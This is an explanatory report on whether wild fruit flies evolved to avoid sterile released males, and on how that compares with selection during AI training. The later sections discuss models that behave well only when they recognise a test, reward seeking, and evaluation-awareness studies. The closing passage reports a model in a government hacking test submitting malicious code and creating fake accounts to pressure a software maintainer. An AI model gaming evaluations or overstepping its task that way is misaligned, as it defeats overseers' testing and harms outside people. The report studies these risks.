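| Places where wild flies persist among sterile ones | Hot spots formed in the south and around an oil storage base | Documented, but their effect on female choice is inferred |
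| Discrimination already common | Wild females may have rejected factory males that courted them | Inferred from mating studies |
| Absolute preference | The population died out, so such females were probably absent or very rare | Inferred |

The staff used trap ratios to decide where to add releases, aiming to raise the ratio where it was low. Like proportional release, this responded to the wild population, but the staff kept up the general releases as wild flies became scarce. Killing most of the wild males beforehand also helped. In the running example, reducing the wild males from 1 million to 50,000 would raise the preference a female needs in the first generation of releases from 2.25 to 45.

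Even a strong preference for wild males would not have saved the population at the ratios the campaign eventually reached. On Miyako, all the traps exceeded 100 sterile flies per wild one in the final stage. If b was 5 and the sterile males were fully competitive, a female would have needed a preference of more than 25 to replace herself at that ratio. With competitiveness at 0.2, roughly the field estimate for the factory strain, a preference of 5 would have been enough. The sterile males' low competitiveness was a separate problem from avoidance, but it made avoidance more dangerous to the program. It is reasonable to assume similar final ratios on Okinawa Island, where staff used the same strategy, but Kakinohana and colleagues give the figures by stage only for Miyako.

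The decline took longer in the Okinawa group than in the models. The population in the running example dies out in five generations, but by the dates Kakinohana and colleagues give, wild flies remained in the group for about 37 months after the first large releases, or about 14 to 25 generations. Most of that delay probably came from hot spots and the staged expansion. In the southern districts growing bitter gourd, the extra aerial releases began 16 months after the first releases, though extra ground releases began earlier. A preference that was already fairly common could have spread during those 16 months, which are about 6 to 11 generations.

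Flies moving south probably slowed the spread of avoidance until the releases covered the north in April 1988. Few wild flies are likely to have come from more distant islands. Kasuya reports that no marked sterile flies released on Miyako or Kume had been found on the other island. Kakinohana describes wild flies spreading out from the oil storage base. These flies could have sustained the surrounding population while diluting any avoidance there.

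The campaign responded to hot spots by releasing more sterile males, which Tsubaki and Bunroongsook also recommended as a remedy for evolving preference. The extra releases would have worked whether the wild population was surviving because of abundant host fruit, weak factory males or moderately choosy females, so the staff did not need to know the cause. Their success therefore does not show whether avoidance had evolved.

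## What happened in other sterile release programs

The case for evolved avoidance on Okinawa Island would be stronger if wild females in other programs had also come to avoid sterile males. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* lists only two potential cases of behavioural resistance to sterile insects, the melon fly in Okinawa and the Mediterranean fruit fly in Hawaii. The North American screwworm program also had problems in the 1970s, but the usual explanation is that the factory males had declined in quality.

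### Mediterranean fruit flies on Kauai

The Mediterranean fruit fly, or medfly (*Ceratitis capitata*), mates in leks, as the melon fly does. *Population Suppression and Sterility Rates Induced by Variable Sex-Ratio, Sterile Insect Releases* (McInnis 1994) reports tests of four kinds of sterile release in coffee plantations on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in the summer and autumn of 1991. One kind consisted almost entirely of males, from a strain whose male and female pupae differ in colour. *Field Evaluations of a Genetic Sexing Strain of Ceratitis capitata in Hawaii* (McInnis, Tam and colleagues) describes large field studies with a strain of this kind.

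In 1996, McInnis, Lance and Jackson reported that wild females on Kauai had become resistant to sterile releases. According to the summary in *The Significance of Genetic Polymorphisms within and between Founder Populations* (Basso, Martinez and Manso, 2009), a test in the coffee plantations failed because local females came to reject most factory males during courtship. In outdoor field cages, females from Hawaiian islands without releases accepted factory males 5 to 10 times as often as the Kauai females did. The preferences of the females from the other islands did not change over the same period.

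Even if choosy females always refused factory males, at least 80 percent of Kauai females would have had to be choosy for average acceptance to fall to a fifth of its normal level, and 90 percent for it to fall to a tenth.

Evolution could have produced such a change fairly quickly. Suppose 1 percent of flies carry a gene that makes females a tenth as likely to accept a sterile male, and there are ten sterile males for each wild one. By the same calculation as for the Okinawan females, about 91 percent of flies would carry the gene after eight generations, and average acceptance would fall to less than a fifth of its original level. Medflies have several generations a year, so the five years between the 1991 trial and the 1996 report were long enough if releases continued beyond the first season.

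The Kauai comparison also has an advantage over the one between Okinawa and Ishigaki. If the factory males had become worse at courting, females from every island should have accepted them less often. If Kauai females had always been choosier, researchers would have found a constant difference between the islands rather than a change on one of them. The main remaining weakness is that the evidence for a change comes from a single treated island. Basso and colleagues mention no crosses to show that the preference was inherited, no test of the Kauai females with a different factory strain, and no later test of whether the preference lasted.

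It is less clear that avoidance caused the program to fail. Wild medflies from the rest of Kauai could probably fly into the plantations, which may have kept the population there alive long enough for avoidance to spread. Once it had spread, it would have made eradication much harder. If females on the other islands had no preference, Kauai females would have had a π of 5 to 10. A population able to grow fivefold each generation would then decline only with more than 20 to 40 sterile males for each wild male, compared with more than 4 without avoidance.

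On Lanai, another Hawaiian island, sterile releases kept wild medflies 99 percent below their earlier level for six months, according to *Development of the Sterile-Insect Technique on the Island of Lanai, Hawaii* (Harris, Cunningham and colleagues, 1986). The method could therefore work against Hawaiian medflies, although six months gave avoidance much less time to evolve.

### How choosy ordinary females are

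Wild medflies can reject factory males without having evolved to do so. *Outcrossing and the Mating Competitiveness of Male Mediterranean Fruit Flies* (Shelly 2001) describes Hawaii's HI-LAB strain, which dates from 1956, as the oldest mass-reared medfly strain in the world. Its males still competed equally with wild males in field-cage tests published in 1983. In 1999, Shelly repeatedly put 100 factory males, 100 wild males and 100 wild females into cages around guava trees, and the wild males obtained 407 of the 597 matings (68 percent).

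In earlier studies, factory males found leks, signalled as often as wild males and attracted females from a distance just as well. During courtship, however, they were more likely to start vibrating their wings before a female had approached, which made the courtship less likely to continue. The females Shelly tested came from Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, which is not on Kauai, so selection by the Kauai releases cannot explain their preference.

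Lance, McInnis and colleagues (2000) reached a similar conclusion from field-cage studies in Hawaii and Guatemala. In *Courtship Among Sterile and Wild Ceratitis capitata*, they attributed the poor mating compatibility of sterile and wild medflies mainly to wild females seldom accepting the sterile males' courtship. Lance, McInnis and their coauthor Jackson also wrote the Kauai report.

In the Los Angeles Times (1993), the fruit fly researcher Kenneth Kaneshiro estimated that about 12 percent of matings were between two wild flies, even with 60 sterile males for each wild one. If this refers to the matings of wild females, it corresponds to a π of about 8. That is as strong as the preference calculated for Kauai, but Kaneshiro blamed it on the sterile males' clumsy courtship. A low acceptance rate by itself is therefore poor evidence of evolution. The Kauai report is persuasive because females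 from different islands responded differently.

### The screwworm setback of the 1970s

The screwworm program is informative because its managers replaced the factory strain. Male screwworms wait on host animals and seize arriving females with almost no courtship, so females have less chance to compare males than female fruit flies do in a lek.

In the 1970s the program's sterile flies became less effective. Bull and Gomulkiewicz, citing Richardson's 1979 article, attribute this to males that had adapted to the factory and mated poorly in the wild. The program replaced the factory stock with wild stock and became effective again. Richardson also raised concerns about differences between strains, but resistance did not make the program fail.

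*Responses of the Screwworm, Cochliomyia Hominivorax, to Two Sterile Male Release Methods* (1978) gives a different explanation for the setback. It describes a trial in south Texas in 1975 and 1976, during the worst outbreak since 1972, and suggests that highly fertile screwworm populations that had survived the winter were the main cause of the 1976 outbreak.

The Texas trial also showed that the way staff released the flies could matter more than their number. At first, the experimental zone received a low dose of sterile flies and had significantly fewer screwworm cases than the comparison zone. Staff then raised the dose, but also switched from small to large containers and spaced the flight lines farther apart. Cases tripled in the experimental zone but rose only 1.24-fold in the comparison zone. According to the study, the males did not disperse well enough after release to reach the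 wild females. That would explain the result without any decline in male quality or increase in female choosiness.

Basso and colleagues give a third explanation, that wild and factory screwworms had become reproductively incompatible. They add that researchers later linked the incompatibility to a chromosome variant that affected the genitals of wild females. If so, at least part of the problem was in the wild population, but the variant could have become common for reasons unrelated to sterile releases.

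In their own work on Argentine medflies, Basso and colleagues found such a mismatch when they gave males of a Buenos Aires strain a choice between a female of their own strain and one from a colony founded in Mendoza, 1,000 kilometres away. The males mated with their own strain 18 times and with the Mendoza females twice. Sixteen other males had only a Mendoza female available, and none mated. Males from a strain with added Mendoza ancestry mated 13 times with each kind of female. The mismatch therefore did not require females to evolve avoidance, and better-matched males overcame it. These were laboratory colonies, so wild flies from the two provinces may behave differently.

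A larger supply of sterile flies may also have helped the screwworm program recover. Science News' *Fly factory planned for Mexico* (1973) describes a plant designed to produce 300 million flies a week. The plant opened in 1976 and supplied both Mexico and the United States. If the new strain and the larger supply arrived at about the same time, we cannot tell from the recovery how much each contributed.

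### What a new strain can reveal

A new strain of sterile males should restore control if the old males had declined, but might not if wild females had changed. However, Bull and Gomulkiewicz point out that a program could perhaps choose a new strain without the traits that females use to recognise sterile males. For example, if females had evolved to avoid an odd courtship song, new males with a normal song would succeed even though the females were still choosier than before.

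Changing the females in the test as well as the males would help to separate the explanations:

| What went wrong | Old strain with females from an untreated area | New strain with females from the treated area |
|---|---|---|
| The old strain's males declined | Mates poorly | Mates well |
| Females evolved to avoid a trait of the old strain | Mates better than with treated-area females | Mates well if it lacks the trait |
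| Females evolved to avoid an effect of irradiation | Mates better than with treated-area females | Mates poorly |
| The old strain came from a different wild population | Depends on where the females come from | Mates well if founded from local flies |

The screwworm program's recovery with a new strain fits a decline in the released males, but it does not rule out a change in the wild females, because three of the four explanations allow a new strain to succeed. The recovery does make it unlikely that wild females had evolved to avoid something common to all irradiated males, since the new strain should then have done badly too. If a good new strain had failed, that would have been strong evidence that the females had changed.

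Tracking a new strain's mating success over time could provide further evidence. A strain taken from the wild starts adapting to the factory immediately. If wild females had evolved to avoid factory-like courtship, the new males should lose their advantage sooner with females from the treated area than with females from elsewhere.

Shelly's experiment shows how short-lived the benefit can be even with unselected females. Shelly crossed HI-LAB females with wild males to start two hybrid lines, each from 250 matings. The first generation of hybrid males mated as often as wild males:

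| Factory-side males in the test | Wild males' share of matings, first line | Wild males' share of matings, second line |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation hybrids | 49% | 48% |
| Tenth-generation hybrids | 68% | 57% |

By the tenth generation the first line was as uncompetitive as the original strain, and the second had lost some of its improvement. A severe drought forced Shelly to use wild flies from a different place and host fruit for the last tests, which could explain part of the change. Shelly recommended crossing the strain with wild flies frequently, for example every year. In Mexico, males from a newly founded strain obtained 36 percent of matings in competition with wild males after about a year of mass rearing, and males from a hybrid strain obtained 28 percent.

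Robinson and colleagues describe a way to slow this decline. A program keeps a small mother colony in near-natural conditions and uses its eggs to start each production run. After up to four or five generations of mass rearing, staff sterilise and release all the flies. None return to the colony, so genes suited to mass rearing have little chance to accumulate. Such a colony would also make it easier to detect evolution in wild females, since the released males would change less from year to year.

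Screwworm researchers have since checked compatibility directly. When the fly infested endangered deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, staff collected larvae to start a colony and test whether the outbreak flies would mate with the factory strain (Skoda, 2025). Staff were already choosing sites for release chambers and did not wait for the result before releasing flies. A test like this can identify a poorly matched strain before a program has relied on it for years, but it cannot show why the strains are incompatible.

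### The *Bactrocera latifrons* experiment

Okinawa later fought another invasive fruit fly, *Bactrocera latifrons*, which attacks peppers, tomatoes and aubergines. *Current Status of the Eradication Project using Sterile Insect Technique* (Kohama and Matsuyama, 2010) describes the campaign on Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island. Staff first sprayed poisoned protein bait and removed wild host plants. In September 2007 they began releasing at least 400,000 sterile flies a week from 40 sites. Workers at the factory that produced the flies did everything by hand.

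Infested fruit disappeared after two months but turned up again in January and March 2009, close to where staff had last found it. Kohama and Matsuyama suspected that a few wild flies had survived there because the release cages were too far apart. Staff added three release sites around the spot in May, and surveys found no more infested fruit between April 2009 and July 2010. The surviving flies had lived with thinly spread sterile males for well over a year, which could have favoured avoidance.

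Kohama and Matsuyama later worked with Kuriwada and colleagues on the laboratory experiment in which mass-reared females of this species did not evolve a preference for fertile males in 12 generations.

How much this result tells us depends on how strong an effect the experiment could have detected. Suppose fertile and sterile males were equally common and equally attractive to ordinary females, and a single gene made some females prefer fertile males. The earlier model gives the gene's share after 12 generations and how often females would then choose the fertile male when offered one of each. The last column shows how many females researchers would have to test for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the result from an even split:

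| Strength of preference (π) | Share of flies with the gene at the start | Share after 12 generations | Females choosing the fertile male | Females needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 51% | about 20,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 57% | about 440 |
| 10 | 1% | 35% | 64% | about 90 |

A test of about 100 females would probably have detected the strong preference in the last row. It would probably have missed a twofold preference that started in 10 percent of the flies, and almost certainly one that started in 1 percent. A higher proportion of sterile males would have made selection stronger and the experiment more sensitive.

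The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that strong avoidance does not evolve quickly in every population of this species, but it provides little evidence about weaker or rarer preferences. Laboratory females may also have lost some of the variation in choosiness found in the wild, because cages favour flies that mate readily. A more relevant experiment would start with females from a recently collected wild population and offer them wild males and irradiated factory males. It would use several separate lines, plus control lines without sterile males.

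### Mating systems, strains and isolation

The four cases differ in several ways that could affect whether avoidance evolves:

| Case | Mating system | Factory strain | Isolation | Exposure to sterile males | Evidence of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melon fly, Okinawa Island | Females choose males in leks | Kept for many generations | Island, with the north untreated at first | About three years | Females less receptive than on Ishigaki |
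| Medfly, Kauai | Females choose males in leks | Hawaii's oldest strain dated from 1956 | Plantations on a larger island | At most five years if selection began in 1991 | Females accepted factory males far less often than on other islands |
| Screwworm, North America | Males seize females | Replaced in the 1970s | Connected by land to infested areas | Many years | None clearly established |
| *B. latifrons*, laboratory | Females choose | Mass-reared females | Closed colony | 12 generations | None found |

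Both reports of avoidance concern species that mate in leks, as Robinson and colleagues' argument about female choice predicts. But there are only two reports, and screwworms differed from fruit flies in more than their mating system. Wild screwworms kept arriving from the south, which would have diluted any avoidance that evolved in Texas.

A strain's age is only a limited guide to how much it has declined. Most of the melon fly strain's measured decline had happened by its 18th generation, whereas the HI-LAB medflies still competed well after nearly 25 years. *Improvement of the Mass-Rearing Protocols for the South American Fruit Fly* reports that another strain remained compatible with wild females after two years and 24 generations without any new wild flies, and suggests that less crowded rearing may have helped. Age matters only because it gives a strain time to change, and how it changes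 depends on which traits factory conditions favor.

The role of isolation is harder to interpret. Both reports come from islands, where fewer migrants arrive to dilute avoidance, but avoidance is also easier to detect there because researchers can compare females with those on a neighbouring island that has had no releases. In a continuous population, females at an untreated site may have flown in from the treated area and be related to the females there, which would make any difference smaller.

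Researchers disagreed about the effect of longer releases. Kaneshiro wanted medfly releases in California to last about twice as long, nine or ten months, because choosy females would eventually accept sterile males. Iwahashi wanted melon fly programs to be short, partly because long releases would select for choosy females. Both effects could occur, since a female may become less choosy during her lifetime while choosier females still leave more offspring. If most choosy females eventually accepted sterile males, though, they would benefit less from being choosy, and avoidance would spread more slowly.

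### How often programs test the females

Reviews often treat the small number of reports as a sign that behavioural resistance is rare. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* calls it potentially rare on this basis, and *Release of genetically engineered insects* describes it as infrequently observed. But how rare it is depends on how many programs have tested for it. Two cases would be a high rate among four such programs and a low one among forty. The total number of sterile release programs can't be used to calculate this rate, because many may never have tested for avoidance.

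Programs routinely take measurements that would change if females avoided sterile males, but that could also change for other reasons. Robinson and colleagues recommend comparing the ratio of sterile to wild males with the share of wild females' eggs that are sterile. This comparison estimates the sterile males' competitiveness, but the estimate falls in the same way whether the males get worse or the females become choosier. A manager who sees it fall will probably examine the factory first, where there is often a real problem.

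The international quality control manual for sterile fruit flies comes closer to a suitable test, calling for regular field-cage trials in which wild females from the target population choose between sterile and wild males. A program that ran these trials throughout a campaign would notice if wild females became less willing to mate with sterile males. But the manual treats the result as a measure of male quality, so staff might replace the strain without asking whether the females had changed. The South American fruit fly study also recommends further field-cage tests to monitor the sterile males' behaviour.

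Adding females from a place without releases would turn this routine check into a test for avoidance. If both groups accepted the same batch of males less often than before, the males would be the likely cause. If only the females from the treated area did so, researchers would have reason to rear their daughters and test whether the avoidance is inherited. Programs that already run field-cage tests would have little extra work to do, although a very large program might have to collect untreated females from far away.

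Wild females can be hard to find near the end of a campaign. *B. latifrons* has no strong male lure, so staff on Yonaguni relied mainly on fruit surveys. These found nothing for a year from September 2005, while sticky traps caught two adults. A successful campaign soon leaves no resident females to test. If a campaign fails, researchers may have several other explanations, such as immigration or poor releases, and little reason to look for a change in the females.

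The published record could also exaggerate how common avoidance is. Females from different islands will sometimes differ by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish when they find a striking difference. If researchers agreed in advance to test females before, during and after a campaign, and to publish the results either way, the record would exaggerate avoidance less and miss fewer cases.

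## How selection in AI training resembles and differs from selection on flies

Training an AI model, like releasing sterile males, makes some behaviours more common and others rarer. Developers often train a model on artificial situations and hope that what it learns carries over to real use. If the model can tell the two apart, it may behave as intended only in the artificial situations, much as a choosy female rejects factory males but mates with wild ones.

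The comparison with sterile flies is original to this report, but AI researchers have borrowed other ideas from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares training with the evolution of long tails in widowbirds and the breeding of tame foxes.

### From predicting text to reinforcement learning

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm runs the model on a huge collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually come next more probable. To predict text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and styles of writing. Developers then usually train it in the same way on examples of good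 answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a program that checks a calculation or another AI model. Nobody has to write a good answer in advance, but the model has to produce one before the algorithm can reinforce it.

Soubki and colleagues used a version called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. It weights each answer by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Like natural selection, GRPO can act only on differences, so if all eight answers get the same score, every weight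 is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theory has a standard equation for this kind of selection. Let p be the share of a model's answers that show some behaviour, r the average reward for that behaviour, and r̄ the average reward for all the answers. Then

dp/dt = p(r − r̄)

The behaviour spreads as long as it earns more reward than average. In biology, p is one type's share of a population and r is its growth rate.

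The equation holds exactly only under an idealised learning rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a model that is a mixture of fixed behaviours. Training changes only their shares, through a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into shares that add up to one. The derivation requires tiny steps of natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the shares rather than the underlying numbers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likewise treats the equation as the limit that several standard learning rules approach as their steps shrink, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) builds a learning rule for neural networks on the same connection.

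Under ordinary gradient ascent, Barzdukas and colleagues find dynamics that resemble the replicator equation but do not match it. The difference matters most for rare behaviours. Suppose one behaviour always earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative always earns 0. Solving both versions gives the time the better behaviour needs to reach half of all answers:

| Starting share | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient ascent |
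|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4.6 | 54 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

The units of time differ between the two rules, so figures can be compared only within a column. Starting from one in a million instead of 1 percent takes three times as long under the replicator equation and over 9,000 times as long under ordinary gradient ascent. Selection on flies is closer to the replicator equation, because at a steady sterile-to-wild ratio a rare gene multiplies by about the same factor each generation. Practical training follows neither rule exactly. For instance, GRPO gives extra weight to a rare success, as in the example with one correct answer in eight.

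Even the replicator equation overstates how easily very rare behaviours spread, because it lets every behaviour grow in proportion to its share, however small. Real training uses a limited number of answers, and a behaviour with a probability of one in a million has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 100,000 of them (0.999999^100,000). It takes about 3 million answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it never appears, the algorithm cannot reinforce it, whatever reward it would have earned, just as selection among flies cannot favour a preference that no female carries. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, who study groups of learning agents, point out that replicator models often leave out this sampling randomness.

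### What a comparable method would need

A training method would be comparable to sterile release if it met four conditions, which extend the ones Robinson and colleagues set for resistance in insects:

| Condition | Sterile release | Training |
|---|---|---|
| A cue separates the method's inputs from real conditions | Factory males have a different song and mating time | Wording, subject or date marks a situation as artificial |
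| Responses to the cue vary | Some females are choosier than others | The model sometimes behaves differently when the cue is present |
| Avoiding the method's effect brings a reward | A female that refuses a sterile male does not waste her eggs | Behaviour that depends on the cue scores higher than behaviour that ignores it |
| The response has time to spread | Several generations pass before the wild flies die out | Training continues for enough answers and updates |

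The reward for avoidance is the hardest condition to meet in training. A wild female meets both fertile and sterile males, and how she treats each affects how many offspring she has. A model is rewarded only on training inputs, so one that behaves well in training and badly in real use scores the same as one that behaves well in both. Training then neither favours nor removes the cue-dependent behaviour. It would favour that behaviour only if some training inputs lacked the cue and the unwanted behaviour earned a reward on them.

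Barzdukas and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning changes cue-dependent behaviours a model already has. They labelled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B, and trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model then answered as each about half the time. After reinforcement learning on A questions only, it answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labelled B. Three other models showed the same pattern.

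The experiment shows that training can select a cue-dependent behaviour and ruin performance elsewhere. It does not show that training selects such a behaviour over one that works everywhere, because neither character answered under both labels. The researchers also built in the response to the cue, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such a response arises on its own.

If a behaviour that ignores the cue is available and earns the same reward, the outcome depends on the learning rule and on which behaviour starts out more common. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers come from a cue-dependent behaviour, 5 percent from one that ignores the cue, and the rest always fail. Under the replicator equation, the two successful behaviours keep their ratio of two to one. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the ratio grows in favour of the one that started out more common. By the time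 failures have fallen to 4 percent, the cue-dependent behaviour makes up 88 percent of answers and the other only 8 percent. If their starting shares were swapped, their final shares would be swapped too. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

In another experiment that fits this pattern, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and trained a model on three behaviours: answering questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refusing later ones. These made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the examples, respectively. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions rewarded the 2025 and 2026 behaviours equally, but the 2025 behaviour, which was more common at the start, rose to 81 percent. Training on 2026 questions then raised the 2026 behaviour to 96 percent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed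 at zero throughout because none of the behaviours included answering them, which left no variation for selection to act on.

### Why traits spread during training

In these models, training only changes how common each of a fixed set of behaviours is. Real training can also change the behaviours themselves, and researchers are still studying how much it does. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses an artificial language of symbols to test whether reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning or only makes existing ones more common.

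One change to a model's parameters can also affect many behaviours at once. OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on beneficial traits into a model's wider training. The model improved on dozens of evaluations of other behaviours, including deception and harmful advice, even when the examples came from a single domain. Fly traits can change together too, as development speed and mating time did in the Okinawa factory. But a gene spreads only through flies that carry it, whereas training on one kind of answer can make another kind more probable before the model has produced it. A behaviour too rare to appear in 100,000 answers could therefore become common through training on other behaviours.

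Soubki and colleagues measured such side effects with the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe evolution. Let s be how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. If each answer's score on the trait stays fixed, the change in the trait's average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. A trait spreads if the answers that show it tend to become more probable, whether or not the trait earned the reward. If no answer shows it, its level cannot change in that step. The equation accounts for each change in turn but does not forecast the course of training.

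To test it, they trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the model did not learn to follow them. When they were right half the time, one of three runs ended with the model following almost every hint, even on test questions where all the hints were wrong. At 75 and 90 percent, two of three runs did. The equation's estimates differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 on average.

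Hint-following probably earned reward as a shortcut, because following a hint beats guessing among four options whenever the hint is right more than a quarter of the time. Soubki and colleagues instead present it as a trait that spread without being a target of the reward. Runs at 75 percent had different outcomes, so a researcher who saw only one could have reached either conclusion. The evidence for avoidance on Okinawa Island likewise comes from one treated population.

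*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for explaining why some traits become more common in reinforcement learning. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

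If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a habit that helps with only one of them is reinforced by 1 percent of the answers, while a general strategy can be reinforced by all of them. *Physics of RL*, a post, presents a simple mathematical model with the same result, in which enough variety can also make up for a general strategy's low starting probability. Something similar could happen with flies if a program kept changing its factory strain. A dislike of one strain's song would soon be useless, but females that avoided something common to all the strains would keep their advantage.

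A model that seeks reward would probably respond to cues that suggest a grader is present. The evidence that reinforcement learning produces such models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader's preferences conflicted with those of their users or developers, and found that versions from later in training followed the grader's preferences more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The results may differ because of the models, their training or how each study measured the effect.

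### Recognising a cue without selection

A capable model may recognise a test without having been selected to do so. Its pretraining text includes descriptions of how people test AI systems, and it may be able to work out from the details of a prompt that a situation is staged. Barzdukas and colleagues write that there is already extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial evaluations from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

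Wild female melon flies may also have disliked factory males' courtship before the releases began, so AI may not be the only case in which recognition arises without selection for it. But the females were probably responding to particular cues, such as the males' song, and a better factory strain might not have had those cues. A model that reasons about its situation could notice a cue that never appeared in its training, so removing the known cues gives less protection with AI than with flies.

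A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, and training can select for a difference in behaviour only if it affects the model's reward. But if the model can already recognise tests, training only has to connect that ability to a behaviour, which probably takes less time than building the ability from scratch.

### Whether training has anything like collapse

The main protection for sterile release is that the pest usually dies out before avoidance can save it, because choosy females need the sons of females that are not choosy as mates. Training has no close counterpart to this. It alters one model instead of removing a population, and the shares of the model's behaviours always add up to one, so when one behaviour declines, others take its place. A cue-dependent behaviour does not rely on the declining ones, so it does not decline with them. In Barzdukas and colleagues' mathematical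 model, every behaviour's share also stays above zero for as long as training lasts. Later training can revive a behaviour that earlier training had made rare, whereas a gene is lost when its last carrier dies.

The average reward rises as a model improves, which makes it harder for other behaviours to spread. A behaviour that earns 0.6 becomes more common while the average is 0.4 and less common once the average passes 0.6. But the rising average doesn't make a cue-dependent behaviour less common if that behaviour earns the full reward in training, because the average can never exceed the full reward.

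Two other features of training give some protection. First, learning slows as success becomes common. Once nearly every answer to a prompt gets the full score, GRPO has almost no score differences to act on, and a rare cue-dependent behaviour with the same score stops spreading. It also stops declining, so it may remain in the finished model. Second, behaviours compete, and if the intended one becomes common first, a rare rival may appear too seldom for training to reinforce it. The same effect can equally protect an unwanted behaviour that becomes common first.

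Training has no mechanism equivalent to the collapse of the fly population, but the spread of cue-dependent behaviour still has limits. For example, developers can discard a model and start again from an earlier copy, which is the nearest equivalent to eradication. They have to notice the problem first, whereas sterile releases worked without anyone knowing whether the females had changed. Saved copies make the problem easier to notice, since researchers can compare a model with its state before training and repeat the training under different conditions. Nobody kept a colony of Okinawan flies from before November 1986 for such a comparison.

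## Whether any AI training method is comparable

Robinson and colleagues called it "inconceivable" that wild females could become resistant to the lethal effects of radiation. Researchers make more modest claims for the AI training methods that might be compared with sterile release. The strongest is "tamper-resistant", which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) use in *Deep Ignorance* for models that withstand a certain amount of hostile retraining, though they also report attacks that succeeded against these models. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest, but write that this is "not guaranteed". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, call a perfect score on their tests "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

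Comparing AI training methods with the melon fly program is more useful for finding out how each method could fail than for refuting a claim of immunity, since no such claim is made here. A method resembles sterile-male release if the model can recognise a cue, responds to it in varying ways, earns reward by avoiding the method's effect and has time to learn the avoidance.

### Training on artificial scenarios

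Developers cannot wait for rare or dangerous situations to arise in real use, so they invent them and train the model to behave well in them. These invented situations correspond to the factory males.

Models can often recognise artificial situations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which kind each was. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

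Part of the score may come from differences that have little to do with testing. About three-quarters of the test transcripts were chats, whereas 44 percent of the real ones showed a model working as an agent, mostly on code. A model that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60. The 12 models did much better, but their scores may still overstate how well they would identify a test that closely imitates real work. Li and colleagues were revising a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. They measured how well models can identify tests when asked, not how often models check for them unprompted.

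The distinction between tests and real use seems to form early in training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models whose parameters anyone can download. In every model they found a layer where they could separate test prompts from real users' prompts with a score above 0.7. In the Olmo 3 models, where they could also examine each stage of training, the separation was present after pretraining, became clearer after training on example answers and then stayed about the same. At least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign of test awareness, so a developer who read only the outputs would see little evidence of the distinction.

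Later training can still change how often a model mentions the possibility of a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. The remarks could have spread along with some other trait, so the rise does not show that training rewarded them.

Some evidence also suggests that recognising a test affects how models behave. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study of tests for covert actions, in which models could behave worse when researchers removed the models' reasoning about being tested. This suggests that some of their good behaviour depended on recognising the tests.

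### The attack during a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

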